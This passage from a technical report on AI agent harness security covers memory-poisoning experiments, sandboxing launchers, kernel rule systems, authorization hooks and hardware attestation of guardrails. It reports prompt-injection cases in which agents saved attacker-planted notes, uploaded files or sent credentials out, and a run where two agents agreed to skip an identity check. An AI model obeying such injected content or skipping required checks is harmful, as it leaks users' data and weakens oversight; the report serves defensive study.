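The last route can get worse over time. Some agents revise a skill after each use, and if a harmful step causes no errors, they may build later versions around it.

The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on Hermes and OpenClaw, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They first checked whether the attacker's message reached the agent's memory. If it did, they started a new session with a related request and checked whether the message influenced the agent.

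| Agent | Message saved | Influenced the next session, if saved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 66.7% | 64.7% | About 43% |
| OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% | About 5% |

The final column is the product of the two rates for each type of attack, averaged across types. Hermes did worse partly because it saved notes more readily. It also put its memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searched its memory only when the agent decided to. Both behaviors make an agent more useful on long projects, so the safer design gives up some of that usefulness.

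These rates may not hold elsewhere, because the study used one model, and for email, Slack and web pages the researchers gave the material to the model directly, with a label warning that it was untrusted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites another study in which attackers got their message into one model's memory in up to 99.8% of attempts, though the overall success rate varied greatly with the model and the memory software.

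Filters designed for prompt injection gave limited protection. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best caught 84% of attacks that contained an explicit instruction but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. For example, a guide to an office network might state that staff normally re-enter their passwords at a certain website. That sentence contains no command for a filter to find, and a real guide might contain a very similar one. Training the filters on memory attacks didn't solve the problem.

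### Checks when writing and when loading

The best time to record where a note came from is when the agent writes it. A *provenance record* could include the source, the session, the date and a hash of the text. This is simple for a preference the user typed, but harder when the agent summarises ten documents, because a model can't reliably tell which document each idea came from.

A cautious harness can give the note the trust level of the least trusted source in the conversation:

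trust(note) = min(trust of every source in context)

Suppose the user's messages have trust level 2, the project's files 1 and web pages 0. A note the agent writes after reading all three gets level 0, even if it concerns only the user's preferences. This is safe but crude, since many agents read a web page early in a session and everything they saved afterward would count as untrusted. The harness could let the user raise the trust level of notes worth keeping.

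Dash and colleagues also recommend a precise policy on what the agent may save. An instruction to "save important information" leaves the decision to the model. A stricter policy could allow notes about coding style and past errors but forbid any that grant permission or specify where to send a password.

When a session starts, the harness should check each note again, because circumstances may have changed since the agent saved it. The harness can confirm that the text still matches its hash, that the note belongs to this project and that it hasn't expired. It can also keep low-trust notes out of the model's context until the user has looked at them. It must do all this before it sends the first request to the model. Claude Code loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of each conversation, and according to Soldani nothing reviews an entry before the model uses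 it.

Instruction files need similar checks. The harness can compare each file with the version the user last accepted and show the differences. It should also log which files it loaded, so that someone can later find out what influenced the agent. Claude Code has a hook event for this purpose, but it doesn't fire when the harness reads AGENTS.md, the shared format, in place of CLAUDE.md, so the log would omit that file.

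A project's settings can specify the folder where Claude Code keeps its memory, but Claude Code applies this setting only after the user trusts the project. A harness would be safer if only the user or the organisation could choose the folder.

### Why signing a memory doesn't make it true

The harness can sign every note the agent saves and verify the signature before loading it. If another program edits the file, the signature no longer matches, and the harness can reject the note. If the agent can't reach the signing key, the same method would also stop the forged transcript records.

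But a signature check would not have stopped the attacks that Dash and colleagues tested. The attacker never touched the memory file. The agent saved the false information itself in the normal way, so the harness would have signed each note, and the signature would have been valid in every later session. The check might even have made matters worse if the harness or the model treated verified notes as reliable.

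A valid signature on a saved note shows that the harness saved those exact words and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show that the note is true. If a web page gives a false address for a company's test server and the agent writes it down, the signed note is false from the beginning. Even if the address was right, the server may move a month later, making the unchanged note false.

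An accurate note can also cause harm if the model reads it as standing permission. For example, "The user approved a release without review" may accurately record an emergency in March, but a model that reads it in June may skip a review that the user wanted. The harness should therefore never treat a memory as an approval. A note can influence what the agent proposes, but the harness should decide whether to allow the action based on current policy and, where that policy requires it, a new answer from the user.

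## Can the safeguards be set from outside before the agent starts?

Most of the repairs described so far depend on programmers keeping steps in the right order inside a large harness, and Anthropic and Cursor both got the order wrong again after fixing it once. A *launcher* avoids that dependence by restricting itself before it starts the harness. It is a small program, and its restrictions already apply when the harness runs its first instruction.

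Suppose a launcher allows access only to system programs, the project folder and the harness's own files. If the harness runs Git too early and Git starts a stranger's program, the trust prompt still appears too late to stop it, but the launcher limits the damage by preventing the program from reading the developer's SSH keys or other projects.

### The sequence on Linux

A Linux process can replace the program it is running with another one, using a request to the kernel called execve. Restrictions belong to the process, so they survive the change of program. A launcher can therefore restrict itself and then become the harness:

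1. Read the policy from a place the project's author can't write to.
2. Start any monitoring that needs root's privileges.
3. Give up root and switch to an ordinary account.
4. Set *no_new_privs*, a flag that stops execve from granting privileges the process didn't already have.
5. Apply *Landlock* rules, which limit the files and network ports a process can use.
6. Install a *seccomp* filter, which limits the requests, or *system calls*, that a process can make to the kernel.
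7. Execute the harness.

Several of these steps work only in this order. CompGuard, a defence described in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026), starts its file monitoring before it gives up root because starting the monitoring requires root. The flag in step 4 doesn't replace step 3. According to the Linux kernel document *No New Privileges Flag*, a process that already has enough privilege can still change its user account after setting the flag. If a launcher sets the flag but doesn't drop root, the agent runs as root.

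An ordinary user must set the flag before installing a seccomp filter. The Linux kernel's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that this prevents anyone from imposing a filter on a program with more privileges than their own. The flag can interfere with other safeguards. Some Linux security modules tighten their restrictions when a process calls execve, but may not do so once the flag is set.

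Landlock denies every kind of access the launcher specifies, apart from the exceptions the launcher lists. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2025) describes two gaps that make timing important. The kernel checks read and write permission only when a process opens a file, so files opened before the restrictions apply stay usable. Landlock also restricts only the thread (a strand of work within a process) that applies it and whatever that thread starts later. A harness that restricts itself after startup may already have open files and other threads, whereas a small launcher can close its files and use a single thread.

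The seccomp filter is installed last because a strict filter could block the system calls that set up Landlock. The filter can't replace Landlock because it can check which call a process makes but can't follow a pointer to a file's name. It can therefore forbid opening files in general, but can't protect one particular file.

A launcher also needs a plan for older kernels that lack Landlock. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever protection the kernel offers and carry on without the rest. That is sensible for a text editor, where the protection is an extra, but a launcher that does this can start the agent without the restrictions it exists to apply. Sandlock, a sandbox for agent commands, will not run on kernels older than Linux 6.12 (Wang and Zheng 2026, *Sandlock*).

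### Restrictions that only accumulate

Every process that the harness starts inherits its restrictions, including Git, hooks, MCP servers and anything they start in turn. A process can add another layer of Landlock rules but can't remove one, since otherwise a hostile program would begin by removing them all. Access requires permission from every layer, so if Pᵢ is the set of actions that layer i permits,

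permitted actions = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Suppose the launcher permits access only to the project folder. The harness then adds a layer for an MCP server, and this layer permits the project's `docs` subfolder and the folder with the developer's SSH keys, which is outside the project. The kernel enforces the tighten-only rule described earlier, so the server can reach only `docs`. Even if a hostile settings file made the harness add a layer that permits everything, the server would gain no access outside the project folder. Seccomp filters combine in a similar way, with the kernel applying the strictest result.

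Landlock allows at most 16 layers. After that, the kernel rejects new layers but keeps enforcing the existing ones. A process inherits its restrictions from its parent, so a program that an outside service starts at the agent's request is not covered. Landlock can block signals and one kind of local connection to outside processes, but the launcher's policy should also block the agent's access to services that run commands for others.

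Some decisions, such as whether to allow a particular web request, can't be made until the agent acts. Sandlock sends these to a *supervisor*, a process outside the sandbox. The restricted process waits until the supervisor is ready before executing its program, so no untrusted code runs unsupervised. For a network connection, the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program can't change the address after the check.

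Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to each start on Wang and Zheng's workstation, and all ten tests of its rules gave the intended result. But Wang and Zheng assume that the harness is trustworthy and mainly expect it to use Sandlock for the commands it runs. To guard against mistakes in the harness's own startup, someone would have to start the whole harness inside Sandlock.

*Airlock* (2026) moves the supervisor to a separate virtual machine. A launcher creates a container without administrator privileges. A small program inside the container waits for the supervisor to send the file policy over an encrypted connection before starting the agent under Landlock and seccomp. An agent that took over its own machine would still have to attack a second one to reach the supervisor.

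### Anderson's three criteria

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, offers a good test of such designs. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so it had to assume that a hostile user could run any program on it. The study proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The mechanism that does this must be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

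Anderson applied these criteria to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted for the program, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

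A harness has much the same problems:

| Criterion | Checks inside the harness | Launcher with kernel rules |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Only after the harness starts them | From the harness's first instruction |
| Tamper-proof | Programs with the same privileges may alter them | The agent can't remove them |
| Small enough to verify | Part of a program with up to 1.1 million lines | The launcher is, but the Linux kernel isn't |

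By Anderson's reasoning, any code that runs without the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two criteria. That includes everything a harness runs before it starts its safeguards.

The launcher's advantage disappears if the harness can be started without it. A developer may start the harness directly out of habit, or a code editor may start it in the background. An organisation could prevent this by allowing the harness to run only through the launcher.

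### ActPlane

File and port rules can't express a requirement such as "run the tests before committing". *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a system of the same name that enforces rules like this in the kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur.

In ActPlane, a privileged process loads the enforcement engine and its initial rules before it starts the agent. Zheng and colleagues call this trust boundary "temporal" because any rule loaded before the agent starts has higher authority, whether a person or another model wrote it. ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network addresses, and the labels spread as information moves. For example, a process that reads a password file acquires a label, and a rule can stop anything with that label from connecting to an outside address.

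A rule can block an action before it happens, kill the process just afterwards, or only notify the agent. Blocking is safer for irreversible actions, because the damage may be done before the process is killed.

The agent can add rules for itself and its helpers while it works:

policy(child) = policy(parent) + rules added for the child

Adding something can still weaken an existing rule if that rule has an exception. Suppose an inherited rule blocks commits unless the tests have passed. An agent that could add its own way to mark tests as passed would get around the rule without changing it. A checker in the kernel therefore rejects additions that would satisfy an inherited exception, as well as any attempt to remove or alter inherited rules.

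With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the overhead of handling a violation.

Zheng and colleagues tested safety on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, each of which required an unsafe action to complete. Before the agent started, a model wrote rules for each task from its description. The agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks without ActPlane, and ActPlane stopped it in time in 78 of those (74%). ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it. If that means 16% of the other 255 tasks, ActPlane interfered with about one safe run for every two unsafe ones it stopped.

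The 74% comes from tasks that were themselves unsafe, often openly enough for a model to identify what to forbid from the description. It doesn't measure protection against hostile projects, where the task can be ordinary and its description gives no sign of an attack hidden in the project's files. The experiment also had no group in which the rules loaded late, so it can't show how much the early start contributed.

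ActPlane missed the other 28 cases because the harm was in a chat message, in the content of a file, or in a change inside a separate service such as a database. Zheng and colleagues also exclude attacks on the kernel. A rule that names a program, such as `git`, doesn't apply to a different program that does the same job.

The ActPlane paper also excludes the compiler, which turns written rules into kernel rules, from the trusted computing base. It argues that compiler bugs can weaken only the agent's own rules. But the compiler also translates the initial rules, so a bug could presumably produce a faulty initial rule that nobody can then loosen or notice.

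### Checks before each tool call

Kernel rules control actions without taking their purpose into account. A harness can check purpose with an *authorization hook*, which runs before each tool call and allows or blocks it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one called the Open Agent Passport. A signed file lists what the agent may do, including limits on spending and on who may receive money. If an agent with a $100 limit tries to charge $500 through an approved payment service, a sandbox allows the connection, but the hook blocks the payment.

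Uchibeke, whose company develops the system, tested it in a public contest to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, but Uchibeke's comparison describes that policy as having no permitted capabilities and a limit of $0, so it should have stopped every transfer anyway. The contest does show that persuading the model didn't change the hook's decision. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, not counting the time to reach them.

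The hook works only if the harness calls it. In Claude Code, hooks come from settings files, so the harness has to load those files first. According to Anthropic's hook documentation, the hook for checking tool use runs on tool calls in the agent's main loop. A Git command that the harness runs at startup isn't a tool call, so it doesn't trigger the hook. Anthropic also explains that a Claude Code hook that doesn't block a call can exit silently and leave the decision to the normal permission rules. The same thing happens if the hook never loaded, so a missing hook is easy to overlook.

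Even a properly loaded hook may check only the start of an action, such as a request to run a build script. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 190 recorded sequences of agent actions, of which 114 broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three methods that examine tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. Those three methods detected almost none of the violations when the forbidden action was inside a file that looked harmless.

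Kernel rules had a different weakness, because the agent couldn't tell from a bare refusal what it had done wrong. When ActPlane didn't explain the rule, it detected nearly as many violations, but the agent then complied in only 31.4% of the detected cases, compared with 97.7% with explanations.

Checks based on the user's intentions can also fail. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code in February 2026. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repetitions. The checks found nothing unusual because the request came from the user. Rules that keep credentials out of the agent's reach would have worked regardless of who made the request.

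An agent that spends money or handles customer records therefore needs both kinds of check. The kernel rules should take effect first, because they also limit what can happen while the harness loads its hooks.

### Protecting the launcher's own settings

A launcher could fail as Gemini CLI's sandbox did, by using a stranger's settings or environment variables. It should read its policy from a file that only the user or an administrator can change, and build a fresh environment for the harness instead of passing on the variables it finds.

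The agent must not be able to write to that file either, or to anything that decides whether the launcher runs. If the agent changed the developer's shell profile, a file of commands that a terminal runs when it opens, the usual command could start the harness directly next time, bypassing the launcher. CompGuard makes shell profiles read-only for this reason, along with system programs, Git's hooks and the project's Git configuration. Making the Git configuration read-only stops the agent from adding a hostile setting, but it doesn't protect against one that came with the project.

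### Rules broad enough for a whole session

A launcher has to set its limits before anyone knows what the agent will do. Installing a project's libraries needs network access, but running its tests usually doesn't. If a session does both, the launcher has to permit network access throughout, even while the tests run.

The launcher must also let the harness reach its model and save transcripts. Every hook and MCP server the harness starts inherits these permissions, so a hostile one could alter a transcript. The harness can add narrower restrictions for each program, but it must again apply them before the program starts. If it gets the order wrong, the launcher's broader restrictions still limit the damage.

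Some useful work becomes impossible. With no_new_privs set, for example, an agent can't use `sudo` to install a system package, because `sudo` can no longer gain root privileges.

Such drawbacks can lead a company to weaken a good design. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine. Unlike Claude Code, it had no process outside the sandbox that could run a command unsandboxed. But when the virtual machine failed to start, users couldn't use Cowork at all, even to fix the problem. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside the virtual machine. It separately moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need other programs on the user's computer.

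Anthropic says moving the first part had little effect on security because the virtual machine still contains the code the agent runs. That is plausible, but local MCP servers now run outside any boundary, so it matters again whether Cowork starts one before the user or an administrator approves it.

Rules can also be too coarse to prevent harm. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's servers, and an outside researcher showed that a hidden instruction in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to those servers using an attacker's key. The network rule allowed the upload because it checked the address, which was a permitted one. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own credential.

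### Files that act after the session

A boundary around the agent doesn't cover programs that use its work later. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, warns about this in its *Workspace trust* guidance. By default, an agent in a Docker sandbox can change any file in the project, and the changes appear on the developer's machine immediately. Events can then happen in this order:

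1. The launcher sets up the sandbox and starts the agent.
2. The agent adds a command to the project's build file.
3. The session ends.
4. The developer builds the project outside the sandbox, and the command runs with the developer's privileges.

The launcher's rules held throughout, but they covered only the agent. Under the ordering requirement, the changed build file is a new input. It first takes effect in step 4, when no safeguard is active.

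Docker advises developers to treat the agent's changes like a contribution from a stranger and review them before committing, building or opening the project in an editor. Any of those actions can run commands that the agent wrote. A separate Git branch doesn't prevent this, because the agent can still change the whole repository. Docker also points out that Git hooks don't appear in `git diff`, the usual way to see what changed, so developers have to inspect them separately.

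The review can also come too late. Docker's list of files to inspect doesn't include `.git/config`, where a setting can name a program for Git to run. If the agent changed that file, the developer's first Git command could start the program before the review begins. CompGuard's read-only rule prevents this, but build files can't be read-only, because the agent often needs to edit them. Developers can avoid much of the risk by running the first build inside the sandbox and by reading the Git configuration in a plain text viewer before running Git outside the sandbox.

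## Can an agent prove that its safeguards were active in time?

A launcher protects the computer it runs on, but sometimes the person who needs the assurance is somewhere else. Suppose a firm sends its payroll to a bookkeeping agent that another company runs. The company promises that a *guardrail*, a program that screens the agent's inputs, tool calls and replies, was active before anything untrusted could affect the agent. To check that promise, the firm would need to know:

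- which version of the harness ran
- which policy it enforced
- which model and system prompt it used
- which extensions it loaded, including the settings entries that started them
- in what order the safeguards and extensions became active
- whether the evidence comes from this session or an earlier one

The company could send a log signed by its harness. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a log to one that an aircraft's crew writes about its own flight. The signature shows that someone with the harness's key produced the log, but a company that had removed the guardrail would still have that key. A flight recorder is more convincing because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

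### Hardware that keeps its operator out

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else, including the operating system. The processor measures the code that starts there and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier checks the report much as it would a TPM quote.

Unlike a TPM, a TEE also protects the code after measuring it, because the processor blocks changes from outside. But code inside the TEE can have bugs or load something new, so a measurement can still go out of date.

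According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on how well the TEE is built, how current the list of approved hashes is, and how trustworthy the hardware vendor's attestation service is. The firm has to trust a chip maker, and often a cloud provider, instead of taking the bookkeeping company's word.

### Omega: measuring the whole stack

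Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, describe Omega, a system published in December 2025 that runs many agents inside one TEE the size of a virtual machine. It builds up its evidence in layers:

1. The processor measures a small program, the *trusted monitor*, before the virtual machine starts.
2. The monitor provides a *virtual TPM*, which is software that does the chip's job, and loads the virtual machine's firmware.
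3. The firmware loads the platform that will manage the agents. The virtual TPM records the firmware and the platform, and startup continues only if both match the expected values stored in the monitor.
4. The platform checks the graphics processor that will run the model and opens an encrypted connection to it.
5. The user sends a nonce, checks the signed report that comes back, and agrees on an encryption key with Omega.
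6. When someone first uses an agent, Omega fetches its code, model, data and policy, measures each of them, and then runs the agent.
7. After the run, Omega measures the user's request, the user's policy and the result. It returns a report that combines these with the earlier measurements.

Step 3 keeps a record, like measured boot, and refuses unapproved code, like secure boot. The monitor has the highest privilege level, the platform the next and the agents the lowest, so an agent shouldn't be able to reach the virtual TPM. The platform also checks tool calls against the policy, and this check runs outside the agent's program.

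Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. A first request would therefore need nearly 26 seconds of attestation, but later requests could need only about 0.2 seconds if Omega can reuse the attestations of the other layers.

Omega's final report doesn't list when each safeguard started, so the user has to rely on the platform's code, whose hash is in the evidence, to start them in the right order. This matters particularly for the user's policy, because Omega hashes it only after the run. The hash shows which policy Omega had at the end, but the user must trust that the platform enforced it from the beginning.

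Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated proof tool, to show that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system that computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own reports work correctly. It covers only the design of the protocol, so it can't rule out a mistake in the program that implements it.

In tests, an agent started in about 0.1 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds when each agent had its own protected virtual machine. On web tasks, each turn took 5% to 20% less time than with separate protected virtual machines, but 36% more than in ordinary containers. These task times exclude measurement time.

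Bodea and colleagues ran the prototype on real AMD and NVIDIA hardware, but without the separation between privilege levels and with trusted boot switched off. Those two features would make Omega's safeguards start first and protect the record of their order. The researchers estimate that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the time for a task, but nobody has yet tested whether the separation holds against a hostile agent.

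### Proof-of-Guardrail: evidence with every reply

A user of someone else's chatbot may only want to know whether the promised guardrail ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) presents a system for this that uses Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE.

The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a public *wrapper*, a program that also runs the agent. Amazon's system measures the wrapper when it loads. The wrapper's startup script isolates the network, starts the proxies, registers the guardrail and then runs the agent. The developer's own additions to the agent can stay private and are not measured. The agent can reach its model only through a local proxy containing the guardrail, which receives every input, tool call and reply.

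For each reply, the TEE can sign

evidence = Sign(hash of the wrapper, H(request || reply))

The user compares the first hash with the published wrapper and recomputes the second from the conversation.

The wrapper's hash and its published startup script can together prove the startup order without a log. The script is part of the wrapper, so moving the guardrail to after the agent would change the hash. Anyone can read the script to check whether the guardrail starts before the agent. Red Hat's engineers similarly proposed embedding GRUB2's configuration in the program itself.

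Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code ten times, the evidence a hundred times and the reply a hundred times. The user's check caught every change. In their Telegram demonstration, however, the signed hash leaves out the user's request. The evidence then shows that a reply passed through the guardrail, but not which request it answered, so a dishonest developer could presumably present a genuine "yes" as the answer to a different request.

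Running in the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and producing the evidence took another tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), while an ordinary one that could run the same agent cost $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month). A business could easily afford the more expensive server, but a hobbyist might not be able to.

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. The guardrail has to be public, so a malicious developer can practise getting around it. The agent might also exploit a bug in the wrapper, for example by running commands inside the TEE. As protection, they suggest letting developers add only prompts and other files that can't run. That would exclude hooks and local MCP servers, the extensions with the most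 serious ordering problems.

The TEE also does not cover what happens beyond the network connection. Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service, so the evidence shows that the wrapper sent a request to that service, but the user has to trust that the service ran the right model.

### A genuine guardrail that starts too late

A coding harness may load dozens of components, and the set can change from one project to the next. Suppose a harness has a genuine guardrail, with the expected hash, and a plugin with a session-start hook. Because of a bug, the hook runs before the guardrail loads and sends a password to a stranger.

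Whether a verifier notices depends on the kind of evidence it receives:

| Evidence | If the start was correct | If the hook ran first | Reveals the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of components, sorted by name | Guardrail, harness, hook | Guardrail, harness, hook | No |
| Ordered log that omits the hook | Harness, guardrail | Harness, guardrail | No |
| Ordered log that includes the hook | Harness, guardrail, hook | Harness, hook, guardrail | Yes |

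In the middle row, the log would match a hardware register, because neither contains the hook. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) has the same limit on ordinary computers. It intercepts every message between a virtual machine and its emulated TPM, so it can detect log entries that someone has dropped, added or reordered. But it can't detect a component that the machine never measured, because such a component produces no message.

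The verifier therefore needs some other reason to believe that nothing ran unrecorded. The shared start function suggested earlier for enforcing trust could also measure each program before running it. The harness's hash would be good evidence that its log is complete if someone had checked the source code for this behavior, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

As in measured boot, the harness also has to measure each program before running it. If it hashed all its extensions in one pass at the end of startup, it would record the order in which it hashed them, not the order in which they ran.

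Loading a guardrail is also different from activating it. Suppose the harness measures the guardrail's file, runs the hook, and then connects the guardrail to the agent's tool calls. The log would list the guardrail before the hook even though the hook ran unscreened. The log therefore needs a separate entry for when the guardrail starts enforcing its rules, and the verifier has to check that the hook's entry comes after it.

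Splitting the record between registers, as suggested earlier, can also hide the fault. Lacko and Švenda note that swapping two measurements that go into different registers leaves both final values unchanged. The accompanying log reliably shows the swap only if each component finishes its measurement and log entry before the next measurement begins. It would be simpler to record a guardrail's activation and the start of everything it governs in the same register.

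A system may also keep more than one log. On some of the Linux systems that Lacko and Švenda examined, the main boot log omitted later measurements by IMA and by systemd, the program that starts Linux services. Those were in two other files, and a verifier who didn't know about the files couldn't have explained the register values. A harness that logs hooks in one file and guardrails in another would need a shared counter to show which came first.

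### Measuring skills before a session

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes measuring an agent's skills and tools together with its harness and model when a session starts. The set would then stay fixed until the session ended, so a single report could show a remote party the complete list of available tools.

They call the idea speculative, and nobody has built it. A fixed set would prevent the harness from discovering a new skill in a subfolder hours later, which is good for security but inconvenient for developers who rely on that feature. The harness could still run a measured skill before its guardrail, so the report would also need an ordered log.

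A valid report wouldn't show that the skills were suitable for the task or free of bugs. Kurtz and Krawiecka also describe a *composition problem*, in which tools that are harmless separately become dangerous together. For example, a tool that reads salary files and one that posts to websites could both be genuine and approved, but an agent with both could publish the salaries.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) relies on signatures instead of hardware measurements. The operator gives each skill a verification level before the harness starts, and the harness never raises it during the session, so a running agent can't promote its own skills. A signed level shows only what someone concluded about a skill. A remote party would still need evidence that the harness had checked the level before running the skill.

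### Checking the model, tools and prompt

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) designed a system for agents from different organisations that send each other requests. Before calling the model, ATI compares the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt with recorded values. If any differs, ATI refuses the request.

Nguyen and Husain tested 14 kinds of attack on five models. These checks raised the share of attempts stopped from 0% to 100% when someone had swapped the model, and from 27% to 100% when someone had changed the system prompt. With ATI's identity checks and permission rules as well, the overall share rose from 43% to 84%, although Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the values behind that total instead of testing them. All the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request.

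The speed is less impressive than it sounds, because the whole test was simulated in one process. The test used no hardware measurement, and a dishonest host could report any values. ATI also checked only the first agent to receive a request, not those that handled it later, and it checked that agent only once. It identified the approved tool by its module and function name, so it would probably miss new code under the old name, much as Cursor missed changes to an approved MCP server.

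ATI makes its comparison just before the model runs. That is early enough for a system prompt, but a session-start hook could already have done damage by then. ATI's signed log wouldn't help much either, because it records tool calls rather than startup. It also can't detect entries deleted from the end.

### Attaching hardware evidence to an action

An *action evidence package* is a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what happened. Sokolov proposes combining the hash of an action's outcome with a fresh nonce and having a TPM sign both along with its register values. A verifier could then check the record and the state of the machine together.

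In Sokolov's experiment, a fresh quote with the expected measurements received the verdict "Attested". Changing the measurement that represented the model produced "Contested", and replaying an old quote produced "Expired". The verifier rejected a forged outcome because it didn't match the quote. "Contested" is the most useful of these verdicts because it can reveal that the machine was running the wrong model even when the agent's record makes an action look properly authorised.

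The experiment used an emulated TPM, an invented action record and a stand-in for the model's hash, so it tests the logic of the method but not its security. It also doesn't record when the agent's safeguards started. A harness could include its startup log in the package, but someone would have to solve the ordering and completeness problems first.

The five designs are at very different stages:

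| Design | What it measures | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Omega | Monitor, platform, model, agent and policies | Prototype on hardware, tested without trusted boot or privilege separation |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Wrapper containing the guardrail and startup script | Working system on Amazon's hardware |
| Skill measurement at session start | Harness, model and a fixed set of tools | Proposal |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Model, approved tools and system prompt | Simulation |
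| Action evidence packages | Machine state and the outcome of an action | Experiment on an emulated TPM |

Proof-of-Guardrail comes closest to proving that a safeguard was active in time, because it keeps the startup short and fixed. None of the five has shown the same for a harness that loads hooks and MCP servers from a stranger's project.

### When all the evidence is true and the agent still does harm

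Accurate evidence that a guardrail was active in time does not show that it will block every harmful action. Suppose the bookkeeping company's guardrail is genuine and was active before the first hook, and the firm has fresh evidence of both. A hidden instruction in one of the firm's invoices could still lead the agent to email everyone's salary to a stranger if the guardrail checks the email and wrongly lets it through.

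A verifier can learn a lot about a program's behaviour by measuring it if the program always follows the same steps. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that an agent doesn't follow fixed steps, because its actions depend on reasoning that nobody can fully specify in advance. Passing a test of order also doesn't prove that a safeguard works, because a "guardrail" that approves everything could pass any such test by always starting first.

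The agent's model also shouldn't decide whether to ask for evidence. Ordinary code outside the model has to request the evidence and refuse to continue without it. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were supposed to verify each other's identity. In one run, the agents agreed to skip the check in one direction, apparently because the models treated the rule as negotiable.

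*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that tries to check behaviour directly. It watches agents on shared supercomputers and compares their actions with a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data that the task should need. If an agent exceeds these limits, AEGIS can slow, suspend or end its job. In the paper's tests, the limits alone caught 75% of attacks. Adding patterns from known attacks raised this to 100%, though new attacks may not match those patterns.

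AEGIS collected evidence once a second and typically detected an attack in less than a second. That could stop a long theft of research data, but an agent can leak a password in a single message. AEGIS would also have trouble detecting the salary email if the agent's job included sending payslips, because the address might be the only thing wrong with it. A profile that listed every permitted recipient could catch the email, provided the monitor could block messages before the agent sent them.

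## What startup sequence would meet the requirement, and how can it be tested?

No standard sets the order in which an agent harness should start. The sequence below, which nobody has built in full, combines a self-restricting launcher with the fixes that vendors and researchers have made or proposed.

### Ten steps from launch to first prompt

The sequence is a *state machine*. The harness is always at exactly one step, and moves on only when the next step's precondition holds.

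| Step | Precondition | What it may read | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start the launcher | Only an administrator can change its file | Its own file and the user's command | Stop |
| 2. Load the policy | The launcher has built a fresh environment | The organisation's policy and the user's own settings | Stop |
| 3. Apply the outer restrictions, then start the harness | The policy is complete and valid | The policy | Stop |
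| 4. Open the log | The restrictions are active | Replies from the log service | Stop |
| 5. Test the safeguards | The log accepts entries | Built-in test actions | Stop |
| 6. Read the project as data | Every test passed | A private copy of the project's files | Treat the project as untrusted |
| 7. Decide on trust | The list of components and their hashes is complete | The user's answer, or earlier approvals of the same hashes | Treat the project as untrusted |
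| 8. Start approved extensions | The hash matches the approval, and the extension's sandbox is ready | The approved copies | Leave that extension off |
| 9. Load saved state | Every extension is running or off | Transcripts and notes that pass their checks | Start a new session |
| 10. Accept the first prompt | Every safeguard that the policy requires is active | The user's message and approved instruction files | Send nothing to the model |

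Nothing in steps 1 to 5 reads the project. If one of them fails, a basic safeguard is missing, so the harness stops. After step 5, it can usually continue without whatever failed. If the developer doesn't trust a project, they can still look at its files, but none of its code runs and none of its text reaches the model.

At step 6 the harness parses the files with its own code and starts no other program, not even Git. Parsing also carries some risk, as BootHole showed, so it should run in a separate process inside the outer restrictions. If the policy names an extension as a safeguard, the harness starts that extension before the others at step 8.

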